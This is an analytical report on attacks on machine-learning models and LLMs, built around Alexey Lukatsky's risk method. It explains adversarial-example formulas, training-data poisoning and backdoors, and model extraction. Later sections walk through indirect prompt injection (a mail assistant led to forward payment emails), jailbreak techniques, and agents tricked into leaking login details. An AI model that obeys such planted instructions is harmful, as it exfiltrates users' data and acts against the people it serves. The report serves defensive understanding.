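# Alexey Lukatsky on the security risks of machine learning and large language models

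## Who Alexey Lukatsky is and where the views are published

Alexey Lukatsky (Алексей Лукацкий, born 1967) is a Russian information-security consultant, author and lecturer. He has worked for the American network-equipment maker Cisco and, more recently, for Positive Technologies, a Moscow security company. His audience includes bank security staff, company executives and the officials who write Russia's security rules.

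Machine-learning security is a young branch of that trade. It deals with attacks on models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numbers (weights) learned from data. An attacker may alter a picture so that a model misjudges it, plant bad examples in the training data, or copy the model. With a large language model (LLM), which continues or answers text, the attacker may simply write a message that overrides the developer's instructions. Practitioners have two public catalogues. One is MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attack techniques and countermeasures. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) write in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE built it because conventional security models miss some of the attack paths that AI opens. The other is the non-profit OWASP's list of the ten main risks of software built on LLMs.

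Four of Lukatsky's slide decks, from about 2015 to 2024, show how he reasons about security and whom he addresses, but none is about attacks on machine-learning models. He may well have discussed such attacks on his blog, on social media or in recorded talks, but the account below does not draw on those sources. It therefore does not attribute to him any view on prompt injection, data poisoning or either catalogue.

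### Career and standing

Lukatsky graduated in applied mathematics from MIREA, a Moscow technical university, in 1996, specialising in information protection, according to *Lukatsky, Alexey V*, a profile by PIR Center, a Russian think tank on international security. The profile still lists him as a "Business Consultant on Information Security" at Cisco, and his slides for a 2016 conference carry Cisco's copyright line. By 2024 he had changed employers and was introducing himself as a business security consultant at Positive Technologies.

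The same profile lists him as a member of a Bank of Russia working group on security requirements for the national payment system, and of three technical committees or subcommittees that draft Russian standards for information protection. One of these works with the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), the agency that sets many of the country's technical security requirements. He also sits on an advisory council on personal data under Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, and joined PIR Center's own advisory board in 2014. These seats are good evidence that Russian regulators consult him when they write rules, but little evidence of his knowledge of machine learning, since none of the bodies focuses specifically on AI.

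In the 2024 deck, he describes himself more broadly as a programmer, administrator, auditor, marketer, salesman, consultant, teacher, writer and populariser, with five books, more than 30 courses and over 30 years in the field. He also says he is the author of the project «Бизнес без опасности» ("Business without danger").

### The talks

Three of the four decks are instalments of one talk, a quick summary of the Ural Forum, a conference on security in finance. According to its own history, the forum began in Bashkortostan in 2009 at the initiative of the Bank of Russia's security office, with more than 170 specialists attending. Lukatsky dedicated one edition of the talk to everyone who had skipped the sessions but had to report on the business trip.

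- About 2015, going by the forum's numbering: *Уральский форум за 15 минут!* ("The Ural Forum in 15 minutes!") opens with news from FSTEC, including three national standards on software vulnerabilities and the slow progress of a bill on critical infrastructure.
- 2016: *Уральский форум за 15 минут*, on Cisco slides, begins with threats to banks. Attackers were turning from the banks' customers to the banks' own systems, and Lukatsky expected them to recruit insiders and to look for ways of making money from attacks on exchanges and insurers.
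- 16 February 2018: *Уральский форум за 15 минут* starts from the Bank of Russia's technology plans, among them a fast-payments platform and a distributed ledger. A disclaimer warns that the views are personal and may differ from his employer's.
- 2024: *Риски ИБ* ("Information-security risks") is a long critique of the way companies estimate such risks, with a proposal for replacing it.

The 2024 deck matters most here because readers can test its general argument about security risk on new kinds of attack. Lukatsky starts from the textbook formula, risk = probability × damage, and spends much of the talk explaining why security departments cannot supply a value for either factor.

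Most of them use a coloured grid instead. Lukatsky's example has five levels of likelihood, from "almost impossible" to "very likely", and five of damage, from negligible to catastrophic. Each cell carries a score from 2 to 10. A company accepts a risk that scores 2 or 3 and acts at once on anything from 8 upward. The scores are sums of the two ranks, although the formula on the previous slide is a product. A very likely event with negligible damage therefore scores 6, the same as an almost impossible catastrophe, and the company responds to both in the same way. Lukatsky also criticises these "traffic lights" because the result depends on the skill of the expert who fills in the grid, interested parties can pressure that expert, and the method fails for rare events.

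Statistics would do better only if incidents were random, independent of one another and identically distributed, and the company had a representative sample of them. Security incidents seldom meet these conditions, though a firm that suffers many similar ones may. Lukatsky holds that nobody can calculate, even approximately, the probability of events that are rare or have never happened to the firm. Damage is hardly easier to estimate. He writes it as U = Uₚ + A·Uₖ, where Uₚ is the direct loss, Uₖ the indirect loss, and A a discount factor that depends on how long the consequences last. He warns that the final figure can differ from the first estimate by orders of magnitude.

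Lukatsky instead recommends that top managers first meet for two or three hours to name six to eight "unacceptable events", such as bankruptcy, a halt in production or the loss of a licence. Technical staff then work out which systems an intruder would have to reach to cause each event, survey the company's existing IT and defences, and draft requirements for strengthening them. He allows seven or eight weeks for all of this. The company then hardens those systems until an attack takes longer than the defenders need to respond.

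The approach is attractive because managers answer questions about something they know. But an event that no manager thinks of never gets on the list, a weakness Lukatsky partly concedes when he calls the assessment subjective. There is also some tension in his argument, because earlier in the deck he rejects worst-case estimates as a form of risk analysis for leaving out probability, and the method he recommends leaves it out too. He could reply that identifying unacceptable events isn't risk analysis, and he does treat these events as a category separate from business risks and cyber risks. But a company that can afford to address only three of its eight events still needs some way to rank them.

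In most companies, attacks on machine-learning models would not meet Lukatsky's statistical conditions, because few firms have a record of such attacks and attackers change their methods when defences change. Lukatsky does not draw this inference in the deck, which mentions AI only once, in a list of real incidents meant to show that catastrophic events do happen.

### Attacks with AI and attacks on AI

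In the incident, someone used a deepfake call, in which software imitates a real person, on the personal accountant of the head of a Moscow advertising agency, and 200,000 euros disappeared. The attacker used AI as a tool against a person and did not tamper with or trick a model.

Attacks of that sort fall outside machine-learning security as this report uses the term, which covers attacks on the model. Zegzhda and Poltavtseva, in *Искусственный интеллект в кибербезопасности* ("Artificial intelligence in cybersecurity"), also separate the use of AI in attack and defence from attacks on AI systems. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the attacker has to deceive or break. Deceiving an accountant with a fake only uses AI, but if the fake had been a face and a bank's face-recognition model had accepted it, the incident would also have been an attack on an AI system.

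Lukatsky's employer, Positive Technologies, sells security products and services, so it has a commercial interest in both the use of AI in attacks and the protection of models. In the 2024 deck, Lukatsky suggests one of its products, PT Carbon, for checking that systems stay hardened. The company's study *ИИ в 2026* ("AI in 2026") follows the use of AI in cyberattacks, and its staff also speak about protecting models. In *Рабочая группа №1 по подготовке предложений в нормативные правовые акты*, slides for a working group on legal proposals for Russia's national AI strategy, Sidoryuk, an industry technical director at the company, described the market for protecting machine learning and LLMs as poorly developed. Sidoryuk also pointed to the lack of standards and tests for AI in critical infrastructure and government systems. Both complaints may well be right, but rules that made such tests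 compulsory would also create customers for security companies, which is a reason for caution about anything the company's employees say about the size of the danger.

### Training, use and what an attacker knows

A model has two stages of life, and an attacker may be able to reach either. In training, a procedure shows the model examples with known answers and adjusts the weights to reduce its error. Write θ for the weights, x for an input, y for the right answer and J(θ, x, y) for the error. The gradient ∇θJ tells the procedure how the error responds to a small change in each weight, and each step moves the weights a little way against it:

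θ ← θ − η·∇θJ(θ, x, y)

where η is the size of the step. After many such steps the developer usually freezes the weights and puts the model to use on inputs it has never met.

With this procedure, the model can learn any regularity that lowers the error, even one its developer did not intend. Chistyakova (2025), in *Атаки на модели машинного обучения и методы защиты* ("Attacks on machine-learning models and methods of defence"), introduces the point with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. A model that relies on accidental correlations may likewise seem capable until its surroundings change slightly.

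Chistyakova then sets training beside attack, because the mathematics is nearly the same. The attacker leaves the weights alone and treats the input as the thing to adjust, in the direction that makes the error larger. In its simplest form, which Arkhipenko (2024), in *Атаки черного ящика на модели машинного обучения* ("Black-box attacks on machine-learning models"), gives for images, the altered input is

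x′ = Proj(x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)))

ε limits how much each pixel value can change, sign keeps only the direction of each change, and Proj returns the result to the valid pixel range.

An attacker needs the model's weights, θ, to compute ∇ₓJ directly. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights, as anyone does when the developer has published the model for download. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the answers, like an ordinary customer of an online service.

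An attack is still possible without the model's weights, but it takes more work. If the service returns numerical scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by raising and lowering each input value slightly and recording how the score changes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so this crude method needs about 300,000 queries for a single step, and an operator who limits or monitors traffic has a fair chance of noticing.

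Attacks on text can take far fewer queries. Arkhipenko describes a method that needs only the score the model gives to the correct answer. The attacker hides one word of the sentence at a time and records how far the score falls, which shows which words matter most to the model's decision. A twenty-word sentence takes twenty-one queries, including one for the intact sentence. A second language model, BERT, which the attacker can run privately, then generates replacements for the important words. The attacker discards function words and antonyms and keeps the replacement that shifts the score most. If the service returned only its decision, the attacker couldn't rank the words this way, though slower methods would remain.

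Real attackers often know something in between. Gazizova, another Positive Technologies employee, recounts an attack on the antivirus product Cylance in *MLSecOps-подход* ("The MLSecOps approach"), a talk on building security into model development. The attackers studied public sources and patents and turned on detailed logging. They learned that one group of models classified each file and a second model could override the result, and knowing this was enough to bypass the product.

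An attacker's control over a system is separate from their knowledge of it. Someone who can contribute to the training data may do harm without querying the finished model. In another of Gazizova's cases, an attacker ran malware through a tool that rewrites code, producing files that no longer worked but that antivirus programs still detected as malicious. The files got into an antivirus model's training data, and the model became worse at detecting the original malware. The attacker didn't need access to the weights or the company's network, only a way for outsiders' files to reach the training set.

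## Attacks on machine-learning models before chatbots, and MITRE ATLAS

Researchers knew how to fool, corrupt and copy models years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Russian practitioners were discussing these attacks too. OFFZONE's *Attacks on AI made easy* (2022), a half-hour talk in Russian at a security conference that August, covered black-box attacks and open-source tools for automating tests. Lukatsky's decks don't cover these attacks. The closest coverage from his company is Gazizova's talk, which takes most of its cases from MITRE ATLAS.

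### Small changes to the input

Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Chistyakova sums up their result as "dog + noise = ostrich". Security researchers call such an input an adversarial example, and they usually write the attacker's task as a search for a change δ:

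maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

J is again the model's error, and ε is the attacker's budget. The subscript p determines how the attacker measures the size of the change. With p = 1 it is the sum of the individual changes, with p = 2 the ordinary straight-line distance, and with p = ∞ the largest single change. A defence that holds under one measure may fail under another, because the same change can have very different sizes. For example, changing each of the 150,528 values in a colour picture by 0.01 gives a size of 0.01 under p = ∞ but about 3.9 under p = 2, while turning one value from fully off to fully on gives a size of 1 under both.

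Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). For small changes, the error behaves almost like a straight-line function of the input:

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + Σ δᵢgᵢ

where gᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to input value i. If no value may change by more than ε, each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Hence the sign function in the attack formula from Arkhipenko's slides. The slopes' sizes don't affect the direction of the step, though they do determine how much it achieves.

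For example, suppose a linear model multiplies 1,000 features by weights whose average absolute value is 0.1, then adds up the results. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.05 can raise the score by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5 by increasing the features with positive weights and decreasing the rest. If the model converts its score s into a probability with the usual logistic formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), raising the score from −2.5 to 2.5 increases the estimated probability that a file is harmless from 7.6% to 92.4%.

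Random noise of the same size would have little effect, because most of the pushes cancel out. If every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, the typical random shift is 0.05 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.16. The deliberate shift grows in proportion to the number of features, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number, so a model can be robust to camera noise and still be highly vulnerable to deliberate attack.

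The experiments supported this. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each value in a picture of a panda by at most 0.007, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a well-known classifier's answer changed from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%. On handwritten digits, where they allowed much larger changes of up to 0.25, one network misread 89.4% of the altered images. When they also trained the network on altered images, its error rate on such images fell to 17.9%, which is a big improvement but still poor for a security product.

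Arkhipenko gives two further versions of the attack. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer y′ steps in the direction that reduces the error for y′, instead of the one that increases it for the right answer. A stronger attack takes many small steps:

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y)))

After each step of size α, the attacker recomputes the gradient at the new point, and Proj brings the input back within the budget. Recomputing helps because a deep network is only approximately linear, and the approximation gets worse with distance.

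The linear account is probably incomplete. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures slightly so that a classifier gave them the wrong label, then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures with those wrong labels. To a person, the training set would have looked mislabelled, with dogs marked "cat", for example. Yet the new classifier did far better than chance on ordinary pictures with correct labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs, although people don't see them. On this view, the weakness comes from what the training procedure rewards, which makes it harder to fix than a programming error.

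Szegedy and colleagues also found that an altered picture often fools other networks, even ones trained on different data, so an attacker can prepare the picture on a private model and try it on someone else's. The attacker also doesn't need to edit a digital file. *Атаки на искусственный интеллект* ("Attacks on artificial intelligence"), by the Kaspersky researchers Chistyakov and Andreev, includes a picture that fools a program for detecting people.

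Defences have a poor record. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted, and broke six completely and one partly. Many of the nine only made the gradient hard to compute, which an attacker could work around. Gavva and Kalinin (2026), at St Petersburg Polytechnic University, propose an ensemble of models that the system reconfigures as it runs. This is reasonable, since an attacker who tunes an input to one combination of models may face a different one, but an input that fools most of the models would probably still work after the change. A fair test needs an attacker who knows that the ensemble changes and attacks many combinations at once.

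### Corrupting the training data

Data poisoning happens before the model goes into use. The simplest kind corrupts the labels in the training data. Someone who controls many accounts on a mail service could mark spam as legitimate, and a filter that learns from those marks would start letting it through. Correct labels counteract the bad ones during training, so the attacker usually needs to corrupt a sizeable share of the relevant data, and the developer may see the damage in ordinary accuracy tests.

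A backdoor is harder to find. The attacker adds examples that contain a trigger t, such as a small sticker in a picture, together with the answer y* that the attacker wants. If these make up a share ρ of the training data, the procedure minimises

(1 − ρ)·(average error on clean examples) + ρ·(average error on triggered examples, with y* as the answer)

A model with a backdoor can work normally on ordinary inputs because they do not contain the trigger that activates it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this in *BadNets* (2017) with a classifier of American road signs. It classified normal signs about as well as a clean model, but misclassified most stop signs bearing a particular sticker as speed-limit signs.

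A company that downloads a finished model faces the same danger, even if it collected no data itself. Kaspersky's *Models* lists the delivery of undocumented functions among the reasons models are a major route of attack, and also cites their number of parameters, sometimes trillions. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights the way an auditor can read suspicious source code, line by line.

An attacker can poison a language model's training data by publishing ordinary web pages. Nover's *Warning* describes people manipulating known source material to change a generative model's understanding of an issue. Such poisoning has to compete with everything else written on the subject, while a backdoor with a rare trigger does not.

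Researchers had generally measured how much poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that bigger models, with their bigger training sets, would be harder to poison. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues.

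The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text suited to its size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each poisoned document contained a passage from a normal document, then a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that models process. The attack succeeded if a model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. To check that the results weren't luck, the researchers repeated the training with different random starting points and, for the two smaller sizes, with half and double the usual amount of text. They trained 72 models in all.

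The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not reliably with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made hardly any difference. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

One plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so more of it does little to correct the behaviour. The result is limited because gibberish is easy to teach and not very useful to an attacker, and because the main experiment stopped at 13 billion parameters, well short of the largest commercial models. A developer's later training might also weaken such a backdoor. But anyone can write 250 web pages, so the finding does remove the comforting assumption that few attackers could produce enough poisoned text.

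The attacker must also get the pages into the training set, which may be the harder part. Carlini and colleagues showed one way in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Some large image datasets contain only the images' web addresses, and some of the domains had expired. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have bought enough of these domains for about $60 to control 0.01% of a 400-million-image dataset, or 40,000 images.

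### Copying a model through its answers

A model's file can be stolen like any other file, by breaking into the computer that stores it. A customer may also be able to reconstruct the model behind an online service from the service's replies. Tramèr and colleagues described how in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016).

Take a logistic regression with 20 features, perhaps a bank's model of whether a borrower will repay. It computes a score from 20 weights and a constant b, then returns the probability p. The customer can undo the last step:

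ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b

Each query gives one linear equation in 21 unknowns, so 21 queries are enough if no equation follows from the others. The easiest choice is to set all features to zero, which gives b directly, and then set one feature at a time to 1. If the first reply is 26.9%, b is −1. If the second is 62.2%, then w₁ + b is 0.5 and w₁ is 1.5. Nineteen more queries complete the copy.

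The method depends on precise probabilities. If the bank rounds its answers to whole percentages, a reply of 99% could mean any score between about 4.2 and 5.3, and the thief would need extra queries with less extreme answers. If the bank returns only "yes" or "no", the thief has to find inputs close to the point where the answer changes, which takes many more queries. An operator can easily impose either restriction, but some customers need the probabilities.

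Tramèr and colleagues copied a digit-recognition model hosted by Amazon with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Large neural networks cannot be copied by solving a system of linear equations in this way, but attackers can extract parts of them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than 20 dollars. Attackers can also train their own model on a model's replies, producing an imitation with different weights.

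A copy of a model is useful for more than avoiding payment for the service. An attacker can compute gradients on it on a private machine, which turns a black-box attack into nearly a white-box one. Arkhipenko groups model theft with the theft of training data, which includes reconstructing training examples from a model and finding out whether a given person's record was among them. For a bank or hospital, theft of training data may be more damaging than model theft because the data belong to other people.

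### The catalogue

By 2020 there were hundreds of papers on these attacks, but companies had done little about them. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. That October, MITRE, Microsoft and other organisations, including IBM and NVIDIA, published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of attack methods in a format that security staff already knew. SecurityLab.ru, a news site run by Positive Technologies, introduced it to Russian readers as a way to classify the methods attackers use to sabotage models.

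MITRE published the successor, ATLAS, in 2021, according to *MITRE ATLASとは何か?* ("What is MITRE ATLAS?", 2025), part of a Japanese series by the security company Trend Micro. ATLAS takes its form from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. In both, a tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, such as reconnaissance or gaining access, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS divides some techniques into sub-techniques and adds mitigations, which are countermeasures, and case studies that trace an attack from one technique to the next. MITRE describes the methods in ATLAS as complementary to those in ATT&CK, so a defender needs both.

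The catalogue has grown quickly, mostly in late 2025:

| Date | Version | Tactics | Techniques | Count given by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 4.9.0 | 15 | 68 | Trend Micro |
| October 2025 | not given | 15 | 66 | Vectra AI |
| November 2025 | 5.1.0 | 16 | 84 | Vectra AI |
| February 2026 | 5.4.0 | 16 | 84 | Inside Job |

The February figures, from Inside Job's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), also include 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, gives the same totals for November but adds that later updates brought in techniques for attacking AI agents. Those additions should have raised the totals, so one of the two counts is probably out of date. The discrepancy hardly matters for a defender, because the increase of 18 techniques between October and November 2025 reflects MITRE's decisions about what to add and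 how finely to divide it, rather than new inventions by attackers.

Vectra AI also estimates that about 70% of the mitigations correspond to security controls that organisations already have. The company sells security monitoring and has a reason to make adoption sound easy, but the figure fits Gazizova's presentation of the subject. Gazizova begins a list of threats to AI with "all the classic threats to applications", then adds poisoning, evasion and theft of a model through its interface. Another slide lists defences for stages of a model's life from data collection to monitoring, including detectors of poisoned data, code analysers and a scan of the model.

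### What the cases can prove

Two of the four cases in Gazizova's talk look different when compared with the original accounts. The slide on Cylance attributes the attack to "злоумышленники" (malicious actors), but it was the work of researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, who published it in 2019. Cylance was a good target for such a test because, as Chistyakov and Andreev recall, makers of "next-generation" products had proclaimed the death of traditional antivirus and its replacement by AI. The researchers learned that a second model could overrule the first, so they appended strings of text from a harmless video game to malicious files. Close to 90% of 384 malware samples then got past the detector. The attack didn't require a gradient, only knowledge of what the second model treated as a sign of a harmless program.

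In the malware-dataset case, somebody uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service through which antivirus companies share samples. According to Gazizova's slide, this worsened detection of the original malware. MITRE's more cautious entry reports that several antivirus companies began to label the copies as ransomware, although most of the copies would not run, and classes this as poisoning of training data. It doesn't report a measured fall in any product's ability to detect the original, and the uploader's purpose is unclear. The case is good evidence that outsiders can get junk into a shared training source, but it does little to show that a model became worse as a result.

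In the remaining two cases, attackers caused real harm by targeting the software around the models rather than the models themselves. In one, they exploited a flaw in Ray, a framework for running machine-learning jobs on many computers, to run their own code on the machines that hosted the models. In the other, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public store of Python software, under the name of a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. Python's installer gave PyPI priority and downloaded the malicious package, which collected information about the machine and stole confidential data. *MITRE ATLAS*, a talk by Liaghati (2025) hosted by the American standards agency NIST, also includes recent malicious attacks on the systems that host AI rather than on the model itself.

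Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Gazizova presumably chose them for variety. Still, a company using them to guide its spending would do well to patch its servers and check its software packages before buying protection against adversarial images.

The full set of 42 case studies doesn't show how common the attacks are either. MITRE includes realistic demonstrations by security teams as well as observed attacks, so the total is not a count of incidents. Researchers publish their successes, while companies that suffer an attack often keep quiet or never notice. Nobody knows how many models were exposed. If 20 of the cases were real attacks, the catalogue would fit a total of 200 attacks, with one in ten disclosed, just as well as a total of 20,000, with one in a thousand disclosed.

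Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, announced a joint project between ATLAS and MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense to share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities quickly. Better reporting would help, but reports from willing organisations would not be the representative sample that Lukatsky requires before anyone calculates a probability.

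The catalogue is more useful for the second stage of the method in his 2024 deck, when technical staff work out how an intruder could cause an event that managers have called unacceptable. If a bank's managers name mass approval of fraudulent loans, the staff can check for each tactic whether an outsider could learn how the credit model works, query it without limit or add records to its training data. One documented case is enough reason to check, even if the attack is rare.

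## Attacks on language models, and the OWASP Top 10

An LLM takes instructions in ordinary language and may take them from anyone whose text reaches it. An attacker can exploit this without computing a gradient or tampering with the training data. Lukatsky does not discuss such attacks in the 2024 deck, but the deck's method suits them fairly well, since a bank's managers can name a payment to a fraudster's account as an unacceptable event without knowing how the bank's chatbot works.

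### How prompt injection works

The developer of an LLM application usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the application places before every request. In a direct prompt injection, a user writes something that makes the model disregard those instructions. In December 2023, for example, a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website got the chatbot there to agree to sell a large SUV for one dollar. The harm is often modest because the attacker gets only what the chatbot can give one user, but it could be much greater if the chatbot has access to other customers' records.

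In an indirect injection, the attacker never talks to the model, but leaves text where the model will come across it. Greshake and colleagues described this in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). Suppose a bank employee has an assistant that can search the mailbox and send messages:

1. The attacker emails the employee a dull notice from a supplier. One paragraph addresses the assistant and asks it to forward recent messages about payments to an outside address.
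2. The employee, who may never open the notice, asks the assistant to summarise the week's mail.
3. The application fetches the messages and joins them to the system prompt and the employee's request in one long text.
4. The model continues that text. If it takes the attacker's paragraph for part of its task, it produces one command to search for the messages and another to send them.
5. The application carries out both commands with the employee's permissions, so the mail server has no reason to refuse.

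Researchers have done something similar with Microsoft 365 Copilot. Kaspersky's *New types of attacks on AI-powered assistants and chatbots* describes the attack, called EchoLeak, which began with a long email that appeared to be instructions for a new employee but also contained commands for Copilot. When the victim later asked certain questions, Copilot answered with a link to an image and put confidential data into the link's address. Loading the image sent the data to the attacker's server, so Copilot leaked information without being told to send an email. Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2025 and reported no affected customers.

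### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem in databases since the 1990s. SQL is the language in which programs query a database, and a careless program builds its query by pasting in whatever the user typed:

SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = 'Ivanov'

If someone types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, the condition is true for every row, and the program returns everyone's balance.

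The standard remedy is a parameterised query. The program first gives the database a command with a placeholder for the name, WHERE name = ?, and the database works out the command's structure. The program sends the name separately, after the structure is fixed, so the database can only compare the attacker's text with the names in the table.

An LLM has no equivalent of that first step. Write s for the system prompt, u for the user's request and d for the fetched mail. The model produces its reply y one token at a time, with probability

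P(y | s, u, d) = ∏ P(yᵢ | s, u, d, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The attacker's text is part of d, which affects every token of the reply through the same weights as s and u. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the system prompt priority over a fetched document. But a model learns that priority from examples, so an unusual text can outweigh it, whereas the database's separation of command and data holds for every input.

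Input is also harder to filter. A program can check a name for stray quotation marks, but a prompt injection may contain only ordinary English. A request like "Please forward this to accounts" can be legitimate in one email and part of an attack in another.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority. The Centre advises limiting what a tricked model can do, because developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection.

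### Jailbreaks

Developers train most commercial models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon. A jailbreak gets the model to answer anyway. In a jailbreak, the person typing is normally the attacker, whereas in an indirect injection that person is the victim. The two weaknesses are partly independent. A model that never gave forbidden information could still forward an employee's mail to a stranger, because forwarding mail is normally allowed.

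Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, in *Jailbroken* (2023), trace many jailbreaks to two causes. The first is that developers train a model to be helpful and follow instructions but also to refuse certain requests, and an attacker can set these aims against each other, for instance by wrapping a request in fiction or role play. The second is that safety training covers far fewer languages and encodings than the model's original training text, so the model may be able to process a disguised request but fail to refuse it.

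Other attackers approach the forbidden subject gradually over a long conversation, or fill a very long input with examples of a model complying. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues automated the search for attacks, using the gradients of openly available models to find strings of characters that made refusal less likely when added to a request. Some of the strings also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers did not have, just as altered pictures that fool one image classifier can fool another.

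Criminals want models that do not refuse their requests, and sellers cater to that demand. CNews' *Positive Technologies и ИТМО* (2026) reports on a joint study by Lukatsky's employer and ITMO, a St Petersburg university, which found ordinary language models being sold on the darknet as "hacker AI". A buyer may get little more than a familiar model with a jailbreak and a new name, so the number of such offers is a poor measure of criminals' ability to build their own models.

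### What changes when the model can act

A chatbot without tools can leak its instructions or give a bad answer. An agent, which is an LLM that can use tools such as a browser or a command line, can also send messages, buy things and delete files. *Agentic AI and Security*, an October 2025 article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes a test called the "lethal trifecta", under which an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads text from untrusted sources and can send information out.

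The mail assistant has all three, and so does a browser that acts for its user. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, quotes a warning from the browser maker Brave that just summarising a Reddit post could let an attacker steal money or private data from someone signed in to a bank. Brave's researchers also hid instructions in an image, using text too faint for a person to see, and Perplexity's Comet browser read them when a user submitted a screenshot.

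Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. The least disruptive change to the mail assistant is probably to let it write drafts but not send them, and to stop its answers from loading images from outside addresses. If the bank needs automatic sending, it can restrict recipients to its own staff, but it would then lose the feature for customers. It could also keep strangers' mail away from the assistant, which would then miss most of what a busy employee wants summarised.

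The trifecta is about data theft, but an agent can do serious harm without leaking anything. An injected instruction might delete files or change the account number on an invoice. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this by widening the third element to include any change to the outside world. Under that rule, an unsupervised agent may do no more than two of three things: take in untrusted text, have access to sensitive systems or data, and make changes or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person has to supervise.

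Supervision works only if the person sees what matters. Someone who is asked "Allow the assistant to send this message?" fifty times a day will soon click automatically. They are more likely to pay attention if the confirmation box appears only for new recipients and shows the full address and the attachments.

### How well the defences hold

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). For most of these defences, the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Carlini had helped show much the same about defences for image classifiers in 2018. In both cases, the developers had tested mainly against existing attacks, while a real attacker would study the defence first.

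Defences that companies maintain in live products have done better, at least on average. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that screen the inputs and outputs of the company's Claude model. They cut the success rate of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then ran a public challenge, in which four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a single jailbreak that worked on every level.

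Success rates for prompt injection have also fallen. When Anthropic began testing a browser extension in August 2025, attacks succeeded in 23.6% of its trials without safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, and warned that even this was a meaningful risk. If an attacker emailed 300 employees and each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. That calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, a condition Lukatsky says security incidents seldom meet, and these attempts almost certainly are not. The same message sent to 300 copies of the same assistant will tend to fail everywhere or work in many places, and a careful attacker will test it on a private account first.

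Outside tests in 2026 were less encouraging. In June, The Hacker News reported that the security company LayerX had got six AI browsers and assistants, including Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Anthropic's extension, to copy a user's login details and send them to an attacker. The attack presented the task as a game, a familiar kind of jailbreak, to make an injection work. The demonstration doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, but it worked on six products from competing companies, so one firm's carelessness can't explain it.

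Some safeguards fail because they check for danger at the wrong moment. In another test that Kaspersky recounts, Google's Gemini assistant refused to follow an instruction in a calendar entry to open the windows of a house, but complied when the instruction was to wait until the owner next said "thank you". In August 2026 Willison described a case in which the safety check on a coding agent let a malicious program start, then blocked the agent's attempt to stop it. A reader objected that this was not a true prompt injection, since the agent had not followed instructions from a web page, and Willison agreed. He endorses advice that covers both kinds of attack, which is to run agents in an isolated environment, restrict their network connections, monitor them and keep passwords and keys out of their reach.

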